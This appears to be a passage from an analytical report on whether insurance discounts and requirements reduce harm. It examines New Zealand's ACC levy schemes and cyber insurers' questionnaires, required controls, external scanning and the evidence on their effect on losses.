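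The discount also did little to separate safe firms from dangerous ones. A firm with four times the claim rate of another would still have a clean record about two-thirds of the time. Luck matters much less for a company a hundred times larger, which would expect 21 claims in three years at the average rate and 42 at twice that rate.

Luck does not fully explain the differences in claims, even among small businesses. If they all had the average claim rate, about 81% would have had a clean record, but 93% did. Claims must therefore be concentrated in a minority of businesses. But these may have more workers or do more dangerous work, rather than take less care.

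Other businesses paid for most of the discount. The discounts totalled 7.2 times what ACC collected from the 10% surcharges, and much of the shortfall fell on businesses that were too new or earned too little to qualify for either of ACC's claims-based schemes. MBIE considered a smaller discount, which would have cost less but motivated firms even less. It also considered requiring a longer claims record, which would have excluded more businesses.

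Many of those who commented in writing wanted to keep the discount because they felt good behaviour deserved a reward. Rural Contractors New Zealand thought it was working as intended. But when nearly everyone gets the discount, most of the money goes to firms with ordinary records.

### Experience Rating at larger firms

ACC still adjusts the levies of larger businesses through a separate product, Experience Rating, if they have paid at least NZ$10,000 a year for three years in a row. It compares their claims with those of other businesses in the same industry. A good record can cut the levy by up to 50% and a bad one can double it, according to ACC's current guidance. Since April 2026, these businesses have also paid an extra 7.2% so that others no longer subsidise their discounts.

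The evidence that Experience Rating prevents injuries is weak. In 2014, the consultancy Sapere found no statistically valid improvement in claims per employee, according to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2021) on the product. A 2015 evaluation by MBIE and ACC found that Experience Rating did not seem to directly influence how employers managed safety. It found only weak evidence of lower claim rates, mostly at larger businesses in riskier industries.

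If the incentive works anywhere, it should work at these businesses, because they pay higher levies and their claims records depend less on luck. But the pattern could be due to chance, especially if the evaluators looked at many groups of firms. The scheme was also compulsory for every business above the threshold, so there were no similar businesses outside it for comparison.

The rewards may have been too small to motivate employers. Before launching the scheme, ACC had found research suggesting that insurance motivates employers when it costs more than 1% or 2% of payroll and the discount or surcharge is at least 25% of the usual price. The average Work levy fell from 1.15% of payroll in 2011 to 0.67% by 2021. In MBIE's example of the small manufacturer, the levy was 0.55% of payroll and the No Claims Discount was 10% of that. Employers told the 2015 evaluators that the adjustments were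 a small part of their costs and could be cancelled out by changes in the basic levy.

In 2021, the formula still raised a firm's levy no more for a death than for a badly sprained ankle that needed NZ$500 of treatment. MBIE called this an oversight in the original design.

The 2015 evaluation and another from 2014 concluded that experience rating had not led to claims suppression, because employers thought the risk of getting caught outweighed the benefit. But MBIE's *Impact Summary* (2020) warns that this could change if employers had more at stake. It is unusually easy for an employer in New Zealand to hide a work injury by persuading the worker to report that it happened elsewhere. ACC also covers injuries outside work, so the worker has less reason to refuse.

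### Fleet Saver's neglected audit

Fleet Saver began in 2013 for businesses with at least five goods vehicles weighing more than 3.5 tonnes. A business that passed ACC's audit received 10%, 25% or 40% off the vehicle levy for four years, depending on the level it reached. At 2024 rates, the top discount was worth about NZ$104 a year per diesel truck.

A fleet of five trucks could therefore save about NZ$520 a year, while a fleet of 1,000 could save NZ$104,000. Preparing for the audit would not take the larger fleet 200 times as much work, so the scheme suited large companies best. By February 2024, only 37 businesses remained in the scheme, according to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) on Fleet Saver. They had 11,360 vehicles, or 6.7% of the country's heavy vehicles, and one company owned 56% of the 11,360.

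ACC had not actively managed the audit standards since 2013, and a newer international standard had replaced the one they drew on. Two reviews in 2019 found that members liked the scheme and felt it had changed their safety practices, but ACC's claims data showed no effect. According to MBIE, there were early gains, but businesses then "focussed on passing an audit" instead of making lasting changes.

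This sounds like superficial compliance, but MBIE gives no evidence for it. It also doesn't report how many crashes members had or how their trucks compared with similar trucks outside the scheme. The reviews may have been unable to detect a modest benefit.

However, a modest benefit would not have covered the cost of the discounts. ACC put the yearly cost of accidents involving heavy goods vehicles at up to NZ$33 million. If members' trucks were about as risky as others, their share would be NZ$2.2 million. The discounts cost about NZ$0.7 million a year, so those accident costs would have had to fall by about a third to pay for them. That is more than twice the fall in lost-time injuries associated with Alberta's safety audits.

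The road freight industry opposed the closure. Dom Kalasih, chief executive of the industry group Transporting New Zealand, argued in *Ending ACC Discount For Safe Truck Drivers Is A Backwards Move* that ACC was relying on a 2018 assessment and had not improved or properly promoted the scheme since. He also objected to the five-truck minimum, because 55% of heavy vehicles in road freight operate in fleets of five or fewer.

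MBIE accepts that poor oversight caused membership to fall, and it did not consider whether better standards or wider eligibility could save the scheme. But ACC found no effect on claims before the reviews, and neglect after the reviews cannot explain that. Kalasih also offered no evidence that members had fewer crashes.

Members will lose their discounts at different times up to 2029, so ACC could also check whether crashes rise as each fleet leaves. ACC's actuaries already plan to watch for a sudden increase in claims. But one company has more than half the trucks, so any change there could dominate the result.

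### Ride Forever's reward for motorcycle training

The government closed Fleet Saver but chose to expand the reward for completing Ride Forever, ACC's motorcycle training programme. Motorcycles are 4.5% of New Zealand's vehicles but account for 16% of the expected cost of road injury claims. Since 2019, riders who complete the top course have been able to claim NZ$100 a year for two years. MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) on the programme recommended replacing this payment with NZ$78 to NZ$120 off the vehicle levy from July 2025.

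MBIE reports that trained riders have a 26% lower risk of injury than untrained riders. ACC is following about 30,000 riders in three groups, which provides far more substantial evidence than any reported for Fleet Saver. But riders choose whether to train, and MBIE does not explain how ACC adjusts for this. In a survey of 500 riders, some gave reasons for not training that could be signs of risk, such as confidence in their own riding or the view that riding is about pushing themselves, not about rules. Part of the 26% difference may therefore have existed before the training.

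ACC estimates that the programme saves NZ$2.80 in claims for every dollar spent. If this estimate attributes the whole 26% difference to training, the programme would still break even as long as training caused at least 36% of that difference. It could therefore be a good investment even if self-selection explains much of the difference.

None of this shows that the financial reward works. MBIE judged the NZ$100 payment ineffective at attracting riders, partly because they had to pay the full licence fee first and then apply for the money. It expects an automatic discount to increase training by 4% in the first year and 10% by the third, but these figures are assumptions. If most of the money goes to riders who would have trained anyway, the reward will prevent few injuries even if the training is excellent.

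Some riders also objected that Ride Forever is a one-day group course that rewards attendance, whereas other providers require riders to pass a test. ACC could find out whether attendance is enough to reduce injuries by holding a lottery for free places among untrained riders and comparing the later injuries of winners and losers.

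## Cyber insurance questionnaires and what the answers predict

Cyber insurers have offered safety discounts since at least 1997, when a policy that AIG underwrote for online businesses took 25% off the premium for companies certified by the National Computer Security Association, according to a book summary by getAbstract. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, so the smallest customers saved $625. Cyber insurers now collect about $16 billion a year worldwide, and most judge a customer's security by a questionnaire the customer fills in. Good answers can lower the premium, but they often matter more to whether the insurer offers cover at all.

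### From the form to the price

Cyber insurance application forms ask about security measures, which the field calls controls. Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, compared 24 forms from British and American insurers with two widely used lists of controls to see how much good practice the forms covered. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, made a similar comparison with three security standards. They found that the forms covered some areas reasonably well but left out much of what the standards recommend, especially on governance and on responding to and recovering from an attack. An applicant could therefore do well on many forms without a tested plan for restoring its systems.

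The person who answers may not understand the questions. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the insurers' body the Geneva Association, notes that the forms often use highly technical terms and that many small firms leave their computer systems to a contractor. CyberAcuView, a group of large insurers, has helped launch a guide that matches common questions to specific controls, so that small firms can check their answers with tools they already have.

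Insurers in the United States file their pricing plans with state regulators. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, found that many of these plans used a flat rate. Others adjusted the price for revenue or assets, industry and the amount of cover. Only the more sophisticated plans also used applicants' answers to security questions, according to a passage from the study quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017). If such a plan started at $10,000 for a firm's size, then multiplied this by 1.2 for its industry and by anything from 0.8 to 1.2 for its answers, the firm would pay between $9,600 and $14,400.

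Insurers also had little data to calculate what a good answer was worth. Public loss data were so scarce that Woods, Moore and Simpson estimated the size of cyber losses from the prices in 26 insurers' filings (*The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*).

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen summarises his own more recent study in Pain and Romanosky's report. He used data from one of the largest insurance brokers on cyber policies sold in the United States between 2019 and 2022. For 2021 and 2022, the data also included how firms rated their own security and which of them intended to apply for cover. Firms with better self-ratings were more likely to get cover. Scores from outside security companies, which measure weaknesses visible from the internet, made no clear difference to who got cover and had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping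 the amount of cover, particularly for large firms.

Ning warns that many insurers may not have had access to the outside scores, and that such scores take time to prove reliable. His data end in 2022, and insurers have since made more use of scanning. But in the years he studied, a firm that improved its outside score could expect little or no premium reduction.

### Refusing cover instead of cutting the price

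Insurers can require a control as a condition of cover even if they don't offer a discount for it. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, became more frequent and severe from 2019. According to Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), firms that lacked any of 12 controls were then more likely to be refused cover. In one case described in Pain and Romanosky's report, Allianz refused to cover a financial firm with inadequate protection for its computers and network. In another, it refused an airport that had weak backups, limited checks on its suppliers and no second login step for remote access.

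Requiring a control as a condition of cover can motivate a firm more strongly than offering a discount for it. If a control costs $20,000 a year and saves the firm $8,000 a year in uninsured losses, a 10% discount on a $30,000 premium would still leave the firm $9,000 a year worse off for installing it. But some companies buy cyber insurance because a contract with a customer or supplier requires it. If being insured is worth $15,000 a year more to the firm than the premium, and it can't get cover without the control, it gains $3,000 a year by installing it.

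But as with a discount, a firm gains more by faking the control than by adopting it if nobody checks. A firm that spends $1,000 on a false answer gets the same insurance and gains $14,000.

Requiring a control for coverage also gives firms that barely qualify no reason to improve, as does a flat rebate for passing an audit. A firm that cannot afford the control may go uninsured and lose the insurer's advice and emergency help. A graded discount would avoid both problems, but the insurer would need to measure how good a firm's security is, not just check whether it has a control.

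### What a "yes" to multi-factor authentication means

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. A firm can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication while protecting only some of its systems. For example, it might require the code from employees working at home but not from the administrators who can change every computer in the company.

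The second proof of identity in multi-factor authentication can also be strong or weak. According to slides from a 2025 claims study, published by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, attackers routinely get past weak versions, especially where a firm still accepts codes by text message or email. Some methods resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering their details on a fake site. A physical security key, for instance, will not work on the fake site. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that firms with phishing-resistant methods were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds of multi-factor authentication.

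In its 2023 report, Marsh McLennan compared firms' answers with their claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including reports of incidents that led to no insured loss. For each question, it divided the probability of a claim among firms that answered "no" by the probability among firms that answered "yes". A ratio above 1 means that firms that reported having the control were less likely to have a claim.

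| Where the firm requires multi-factor authentication | Ratio | Claims at "yes" firms compared with "no" firms |
|---|---|---|
| All remote logins | 1.25 | 20% fewer |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 | 18% more |
| The most critical data or systems | 0.84 | 19% more |
| All three | 1.44 | 31% fewer |

A discount for protecting administrator accounts alone would have gone to firms with more claims than average. The extra login step probably didn't cause attacks. Firms that use it may be larger and attract more attackers, or the difference may be due to chance. Marsh McLennan concludes that multi-factor authentication helps only when a firm applies it broadly. This makes technical sense, because an attacker needs only one unprotected way in. But firms that answer "yes" to all three questions may also have better security in other areas.

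By 2025, between 90% and 100% of the firms in Marsh's data used multi-factor authentication, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). A yes-or-no question about it can now identify only the few firms that have none. An insurer could learn more by asking which systems multi-factor authentication protects, what share of accounts use it and which methods the firm accepts.

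### What Marsh found in its clients' answers

Marsh is a large insurance broker, and its self-assessment has hundreds of questions. Most concern the 12 controls that insurers look for:

- multi-factor authentication
- encrypted and tested backups
- software that detects attacks on individual computers
- limits on administrator rights
- email and web filtering
- planning and rehearsing the response to an attack
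- patching, which means installing updates that fix security flaws
- security training and phishing tests
- hardening, which means setting up systems so that they have fewer openings for attackers
- replacing or protecting outdated systems
- logging and monitoring
- managing risks from suppliers

The 2023 analysis tested nine of these categories. It left out backups, incident response and suppliers because Marsh McLennan expected them to affect the cost of attacks more than their number. These are some of the practices with the highest ratios:

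| Practice | Firms answering "yes" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software that restores secure settings on systems | 96% | 5.58 |
| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |

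The highest ratio is probably among the least certain, because only 4% of firms answered "no" to that question. In a sample of 1,000 firms, that would be 40 firms. If 3% of the other firms made claims, seven claims among the 40 would give a ratio of 5.8, but four would give 3.3. A discount for this control would also go to almost every firm, so an insurer would do better to require the control as a condition of cover. A discount can influence behaviour more where few firms have the control, as with fast patching.

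The two patching results suggest that some of the practices firms report are signs of a well-run firm more than direct causes of fewer claims. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so patching them quickly should matter more. If every firm that aims to patch high-severity flaws within a week aims to do the same for critical ones, the figures imply that firms with only the critical target had about 19% fewer claims than firms with neither, and firms with both had a further 48% fewer. High-severity flaws may be more numerous, which could explain part of the larger drop. But a firm that can also patch less urgent flaws within a week probably has more staff and better managers. The questions are also about targets, so a firm can answer truthfully and still patch late.

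Marsh's 2025 study, reported in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), compared thousands of organisations' questionnaire answers with claims data. The top four controls were hardening, detection software on computers, logging and monitoring, and security training, followed by incident response planning. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event than firms that did not.

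The 2025 study also found that how firms used a control mattered. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, a firm with the software on every machine would be 27% less likely to have a breach than one with it on a quarter of them, yet both could answer "yes" if asked whether they use it. For staff training, good results were more closely linked to up-to-date content and realistic phishing tests than to the number of sessions.

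### Prediction without proof of cause

Rehearsals might prevent material events directly. A team that has practised may shut out intruders before they do much damage, and an exercise can reveal a missing backup or an unprotected account. Marsh suggests that planning also encourages better security in general.

But the difference could come from which firms choose to rehearse. Suppose rehearsals do not affect risk, and half of all firms are well managed and have a 4% yearly risk of a material event, while the other half have a 6% risk. If two-thirds of the well-managed firms rehearse but only a third of the others do, the firms that rehearse will have an average risk of 4.7% and the rest 5.3%. Rehearsing firms would then have 12.5% fewer events than the others, almost exactly what Marsh found.

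An insurer could use the answer to set prices in either case, at least at first. If expected claims on a $20,000 policy are $12,000, and their cost falls in proportion to the number of events, a 13% difference is worth about $1,560 a year. But if rehearsals don't prevent any events, the answer will predict claims less well once badly managed firms start holding a quick annual meeting to get the discount.

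Marsh also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells insurance and risk advice and had recommended incident response planning long before this study supported it. The findings may still be right, and a broker has good reason to know which clients will make claims. But the data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the 13% would hold after adjusting for size, industry and other security controls. In the 2023 analysis, Marsh McLennan tested each control on its own and warned readers not to add or multiply the effects, because firms with one control often have others.

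Independent studies could help, but insurers and brokers hold most of the claims data. Ning used a broker's records to study who got insurance and on what terms, not which controls prevented claims. Pain and Romanosky cite a much larger effect from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reports 92% fewer claims from organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme. Registered firms automatically qualify for cyber liability insurance, so some may rarely think to claim on it. They may also be smaller or more careful than other insured firms. Without a comparison of similar firms, the 92% figure cannot be used to estimate how many claims the controls prevent.

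### Travelers against International Control Services

In April 2022, the insurer Travelers issued a $1 million cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The following month, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Travelers refused to pay ICS's claim and, on 6 July, asked a federal court to cancel the policy.

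Travelers alleged that ICS had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication. ICS's chief executive had signed an application and a separate attestation stating that the company used it in many situations, including remote access, according to Health-ISAC (2022), a healthcare threat-sharing group. After the attack, Travelers found that ICS had used it only to protect its firewall, not its server or other systems, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known this, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

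In late August, the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, with no cover for any past, present or future claim, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The court therefore never had to decide whether ICS meant to mislead its insurer or how precise an answer on a form must be.

Losing $1 million of cover is a serious penalty, and the case may have made other executives read the forms more carefully. In the first section's example, however, honesty was cheaper than faking for a firm with a 2% yearly chance of a claim only if the firm stood to lose more than $535,000. A refused claim for the full $1 million would exceed that threshold, but a refused claim for $200,000 would not. Refusals also seem uncommon. Pain and Romanosky cite the broker Willis Towers Watson's analysis of 4,650 cyber claims, which found that 92% of notified losses fell within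 the policy.

The threat of cancellation cannot deter mistakes that customers do not know they are making. If an executive asks the IT department whether the company has multi-factor authentication, hears "yes" and signs the form, they have no reason to fear the penalty. The wording of the questions matters more for such customers. A form could ask separately whether multi-factor authentication protects the firewall, remote access, email, servers, backups and administrator accounts, and request evidence for each, such as a screenshot of the settings.

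The penalty also comes after the damage. ICS had no insurance for the attack, and anyone the attack harmed could no longer seek compensation under the policy. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that unchecked attestations are costly for both sides. If Travelers had checked the server in April, ICS could have added the missing protection before the attack or at least known that it was uninsured. Checking every system of every applicant would be expensive, but an insurer could check the few controls that decide whether it offers cover and a random sample of other answers. Insurers could then use cancellation to penalize deliberate lies instead of relying on it as the main way to discover errors.

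### Whether requirements changed what firms did

Companies say that insurance requirements made them spend more on security. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 76% of firms with cyber insurance had invested in their defences to qualify. In another by the security company Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before getting approval. Pain and Romanosky treat these surveys as evidence that insurers improve security, but Sophos and Delinea both sell products that help firms qualify. The surveys also can't show how much the firms would have spent anyway, since the wave of ransomware that made insurers stricter also gave every company a reason to invest. Some firms also don't fully install the products they buy, as the figures on partly installed detection software show.

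Among the firms in Marsh's data, the share with detection software on their computers rose from 82% in 2023 to 91% in 2025, and the share that tested email attachments for malicious code rose from 75% to 83%. This fits the view that insurers' requirements worked, but the data include no comparison with similar firms that faced no requirements. A researcher with an insurer's records could make that comparison because policies renew at different times of the year. If the insurer introduced a requirement in July, the researcher could compare firms renewing that month with firms whose renewal was still months away.

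Studies disagree about how cyber insurance affects a firm's overall security. Oyima-Antseleve (2023) found that publicly traded US companies tended to use it as a substitute for investing in defences. Ning found no sign that getting insurance made a firm's security score worse or an incident more likely. Both could be right if insured firms keep their existing defences but improve them less than they would have without insurance. Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the controls insurers require have had some effect.

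Cyber insurance prices rose sharply in 2021 and 2022 and have since fallen. Trout cites a report by the broker Aon that described the market as still favourable to buyers in 2025. Falling prices make a percentage discount worth less. If a premium drops from $30,000 to $20,000, a 10% discount shrinks from $3,000 to $2,000, while the control it rewards costs as much as before. Falling prices can also weaken insurers' conditions for coverage, because a firm that one insurer refuses is more likely to find another that will accept it.

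There is little public evidence on whether insurers relaxed their requirements. Marsh's figures show that its clients kept adding controls between 2023 and 2025, while prices were falling, but firms may keep a control they have already paid for even if no insurer insists on it. Some insurers have also made applying much easier. In May 2024, the broker Howden launched a platform that asks businesses with revenue of up to $250 million for only their name, industry, revenue and website before giving a quote. It collects security data remotely. A short form therefore does not prove that standards are lower, but the standards then depend on what the insurer can see from outside.

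## Cyber insurers that scan their customers, and whether losses fell

Many cyber insurers now scan a company's computer systems before quoting a price, and some keep scanning until the policy ends, which insurers call "active insurance". The results do not depend on what the customer writes on a form, and insurers that keep scanning can warn customers about new flaws without waiting for the yearly renewal.

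### What a scan can see

An external scan examines a company's systems from the public internet, as an attacker would. Software finds the machines it can reach and records which connections they accept and, where it can, which programs they run. It then checks the results against lists of known flaws and common configuration mistakes. This takes minutes, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and has helped insurers cover more small and medium-sized firms. Large customers still get a closer human review.

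An internal scan can find unpatched or unauthorised programs deeper in the network, but the customer usually has to grant access, as Pain and Romanosky explain. Some insurers also work with companies that search criminal marketplaces for customers' stolen passwords.

External scans are most useful against ransomware. Coalition, a cyber insurer that monitors its customers continuously, reports that 45% of ransomware claims in 2024 began with a break-in through a virtual private network, which lets employees connect to the company's network remotely, and another 18% through remote desktop software. Both services usually accept outside connections, so a scan can often find them and sometimes detect an outdated version, but it can't show whether an old account lacks multi-factor authentication.

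Scans are less useful against fraud. According to Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 58% of its claims in 2025 involved criminals taking over business email or tricking someone into sending them money. A scan may find weak email settings, but it cannot show whether an accounts clerk phones a supplier before changing its bank details. Pain and Romanosky add that insurers may know little about a customer's cloud systems or its plans to keep operating after an attack.

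An insurer that scans its customers no longer has to rely on their signed answers about weaknesses a scan can detect. If it checks every week, a customer will find it hard to get a discount for up-to-date remote-access software by answering falsely. But a scan can't detect whether a customer has tested its backups, so lying to get that discount is as easy as before. A customer could also block the scanner's internet address, which might improve the customer's results without making it safer.

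Security companies turn scan results into scores. Summarizing his research in Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning says these scores help predict incidents, but he warns that some change retrospectively after an incident. If a company's past score drops because it was hacked, low scores will appear to predict hacks in a study, even though an insurer setting a price beforehand would have seen a higher score.

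### From an alert to a repair

Coalition runs decoy systems that attract criminals and reveal their methods. When it learns that attackers are exploiting a new flaw, it sends alerts. Two of its employees, Sezaneh Seymour and Daniel Woods, write in Pain and Romanosky's report that such information is useless to a customer who cannot act on it, so Coalition also runs a support centre that helps customers fix security problems. They add that customers who follow an insurer's recommendations may get a lower deductible, which works much like a premium discount.

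An alert prevents a loss only if someone reads it, the firm fixes the flaw in time, and an attacker would otherwise have used it. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 10,000 customers run a flawed program, and attackers would break into 10 of those 200 without an alert. If 60% of the 200 fix the flaw in time, the alert prevents about six break-ins. At Coalition's recent claim rate, 10,000 customers make about 154 claims a year. Preventing six would easily justify sending the alerts, but the reduction would be too small to distinguish from chance variation in the yearly total.

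Seymour and Woods do not say how many customers fix a reported flaw, or whether customers who fix flaws have fewer claims. Many probably leave them unfixed. In a survey by the insurer QBE, cited by Pain and Romanosky, almost a third of respondents did not know that their cyber policy included any free risk management services. Other firms avoid changes that would disrupt their work, or worry that sharing information will raise their premium. An insurer could ease that worry by promising not to charge more at renewal for flaws that the customer fixed during the policy.

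Comparing customers who fix flaws with those who ignore alerts would exaggerate the benefit, because a firm that responds within a day probably also looks after its backups. An insurer could run a fairer test, and still warn everyone, by emailing every affected customer and phoning a randomly chosen half. If 50% of the email-only group and 80% of the phoned group fixed the flaw, and attackers broke into 5% of the systems left unrepaired, there would be 25 break-ins per 1,000 customers in the email-only group and 10 per 1,000 in the phoned group.

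Coalition's published results do not include such a comparison. In 2025, its claim rate rose 3% to 1.54%, while the average loss fell 19% to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Claim costs per customer therefore fell about 17%, to roughly $1,800. But finding and fixing security weaknesses should mainly reduce the number of claims, which rose. Smaller losses point more to good backups and fast emergency help, and Coalition partly credits faster response.

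The number of claims might have risen further without the scans, since Coalition (2026) says businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as they were five years ago. However, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that the severity of its cyber claims also fell, by more than 50%, and credits large companies' investments in security, detection and response. Part of Coalition's improvement may therefore come from a wider trend.

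### The gap between the best and worst insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) argues that active insurance has reduced losses. The paper ranks the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups by loss ratio for 2018 to 2024. The lowest quartile's loss ratios were consistently more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the lowest and highest quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. The paper concludes that accurate pricing cannot fully explain such differences, and that careful customer selection, required security controls and advice also contributed.

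However, ranking insurers by loss ratio guarantees a gap between the top and bottom. If 20 equally good insurers had loss ratios that varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the lowest five would average about 53 points less than the highest five in a typical year. That is the same gap as in 2019. Chance variation of that size is plausible for a smaller insurer. If an insurer collects $30 million in premiums, a single $10 million claim raises its loss ratio by 33 points.

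A gap that persists from year to year is evidence of skill only if the same insurers stay at the top. Trout and his co-authors chart the average for each quartile of insurers without naming the insurers in it. A researcher could rank the insurers by their results for 2018 to 2020, then check whether the best ones still had lower ratios from 2021 to 2024.

The wider gap in 2020 does not show that the insurers with low loss ratios were better at preventing ransomware either. If claims had risen by 40% at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, each loss ratio would also have risen by 40%, and the gap would have grown from 53 to 74 points.

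A low ratio can also reflect high prices. Trout and his co-authors acknowledge that the gap later narrowed as insurers raised premiums.

An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by choosing safer customers, without preventing any attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate by the broker Gallagher Re that better risk selection could cut 16% from cyber insurers' loss ratios. Scans help insurers choose safer customers, so even a reliable link between scanning and low loss ratios would not show that scanning makes customers safer.

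Trout and his co-authors mention that Corvus and Beazley, two insurers known for helping customers with security, report low loss ratios, but the paper does not divide the 20 groups by whether they scan. The low ratios may partly reflect real prevention. A researcher could test this by comparing claims per 1,000 customers of similar size and industry before and after different insurers began scanning.

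### Insured losses in Germany

Trout and his co-authors also cite what they call a survey of German businesses, in which insured firms' losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Their source, Allianz Commercial, attributes the comparison to "insurance industry figures" and does not describe a survey of insured and uninsured firms. The 70% refers to the "loss impact" of insured firms and the 250% to the "economic impact of cyber crime".

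Those may be very different things. Allianz Commercial does not name the estimate behind the 250%, but the best-known German figure comes from the digital industry association Bitkom, which surveyed 1,002 companies and put the yearly damage to the economy at €289 billion (Bitkom, 2025). That figure covers theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, much of which an ordinary cyber policy would not pay for. Such estimates can also change abruptly. In an earlier edition, Bitkom reported that losses from extortion and disrupted systems had risen by 358% since 2018–2019.

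Arithmetic also suggests that the two numbers measure different kinds of loss. In ZEW's survey *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*, almost half of the roughly 1,200 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy had cyber insurance. If insured firms suffered half of all losses at the start and their losses rose by 70%, uninsured firms' losses would have had to rise by 430% for total losses to rise by 250%. Insurance would have to be extraordinarily effective to explain that difference.

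Insured and uninsured firms differ in other ways too. Larger companies are more likely to have cover, according to ZEW, and they can afford more security staff. *Protection against attacks*, from heise online, reports that about 58% of chemical and pharmaceutical companies were insured, compared with around a quarter of media service providers. If attackers shifted to small firms, losses would have risen faster among the uninsured even if insurers had done nothing.

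The 70% increase may also understate what insurers achieved. If it refers to total losses and the number of insured firms also grew by 70%, the average insured firm lost no more than before. *Cyber insurance* (2024), published by Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, described the market as growing rapidly. But if the 70% covers only what insurers paid, lower policy limits or higher deductibles could have slowed the increase without reducing the harm.

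Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* calls the difference a "resilience gap" of more than 3:1, which is the ratio of the two percentage increases. If both kinds of loss had started at 100, they would have reached 170 and 350, a ratio of about 2:1.

Even a fair comparison of insured and uninsured firms could miss part of insurance's effect on crime. Attackers who find one company well protected may move on to another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also acknowledges that insurance can encourage criminals, since a victim with ransomware cover may find it easier to pay the ransom. If that increased attacks on everyone, insured firms could lose less than uninsured ones while total losses rose.

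### The argument over what cyber insurers achieved

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers never learned to price individual companies' security. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security has little reason to expect a lower price. Insurers also have poor data, because many victims keep attacks secret and attackers change their methods. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

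Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, partly blame competition. An insurer that demands a thorough technical inspection may lose the customer to one that asks only for a form, so brokers and customers press insurers to keep checks light. Insurers also struggle to learn from the attacks they cover. The lawyers they provide to manage an investigation sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, in case the victim's opponents use the record in court.

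Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replied that insurers had begun to solve the information problem by scanning customers continuously and agreeing on certain required controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. He also pointed out that cyber insurance is profitable because total claims are under control relative to premiums.

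Schwarcz and Wolff have the better evidence on pricing, at least up to 2022. In Ning's data, outside security scores barely affected premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, but even with a maximum that large, premiums can differ little for most customers.

Trout is more convincing about required controls, because an insurer can influence a firm by refusing cover, without pricing the firm's risk precisely. His evidence on scanning is also more recent than Ning's data. He shows that insurers can now see more, but not that they reward customers for what they see. Pain and Romanosky, summarizing their report, still urge insurers to invest more in automatically collected security data. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is harsher, saying that cyber insurance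 matured over about 20 years without developing verification infrastructure.

An insurer can restore its profits after a wave of attacks by raising prices, as cyber insurers did, so profitability does not show whether customers became safer. BaFin also found that cyber business in Germany was not always profitable.

Trout concedes that insurers lose an important incentive when they price only by size and industry. He argues that such premiums can still discourage excessive activity, because a company pays more as it does more. This effect seems weak for ordinary cyber risk. If a company's revenue grows from $50 million to $100 million and its premium rises from $30,000 to $60,000, the extra premium is 0.06% of the extra revenue, which is too little to make a sensible manager turn down the growth.

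Pain and Romanosky provide some evidence that insurers can improve their customers' security, but much of it comes from surveys and selected successes. In one case, contributed by the insurer Resilience, a veterinary medicine company with weak controls could get only limited cover. It then adopted a prioritised plan that included better monitoring and tighter control of administrator accounts. The case shows how an insurer can help, but not how often this happens or whether the company would have improved anyway. In a poll by the broker Howden, 35% of insured firms on average said that services before and after an attack improved their ability to respond, compared with 15% of uninsured firms. The poll measures opinions, and firms that value such services are more likely to buy insurance.

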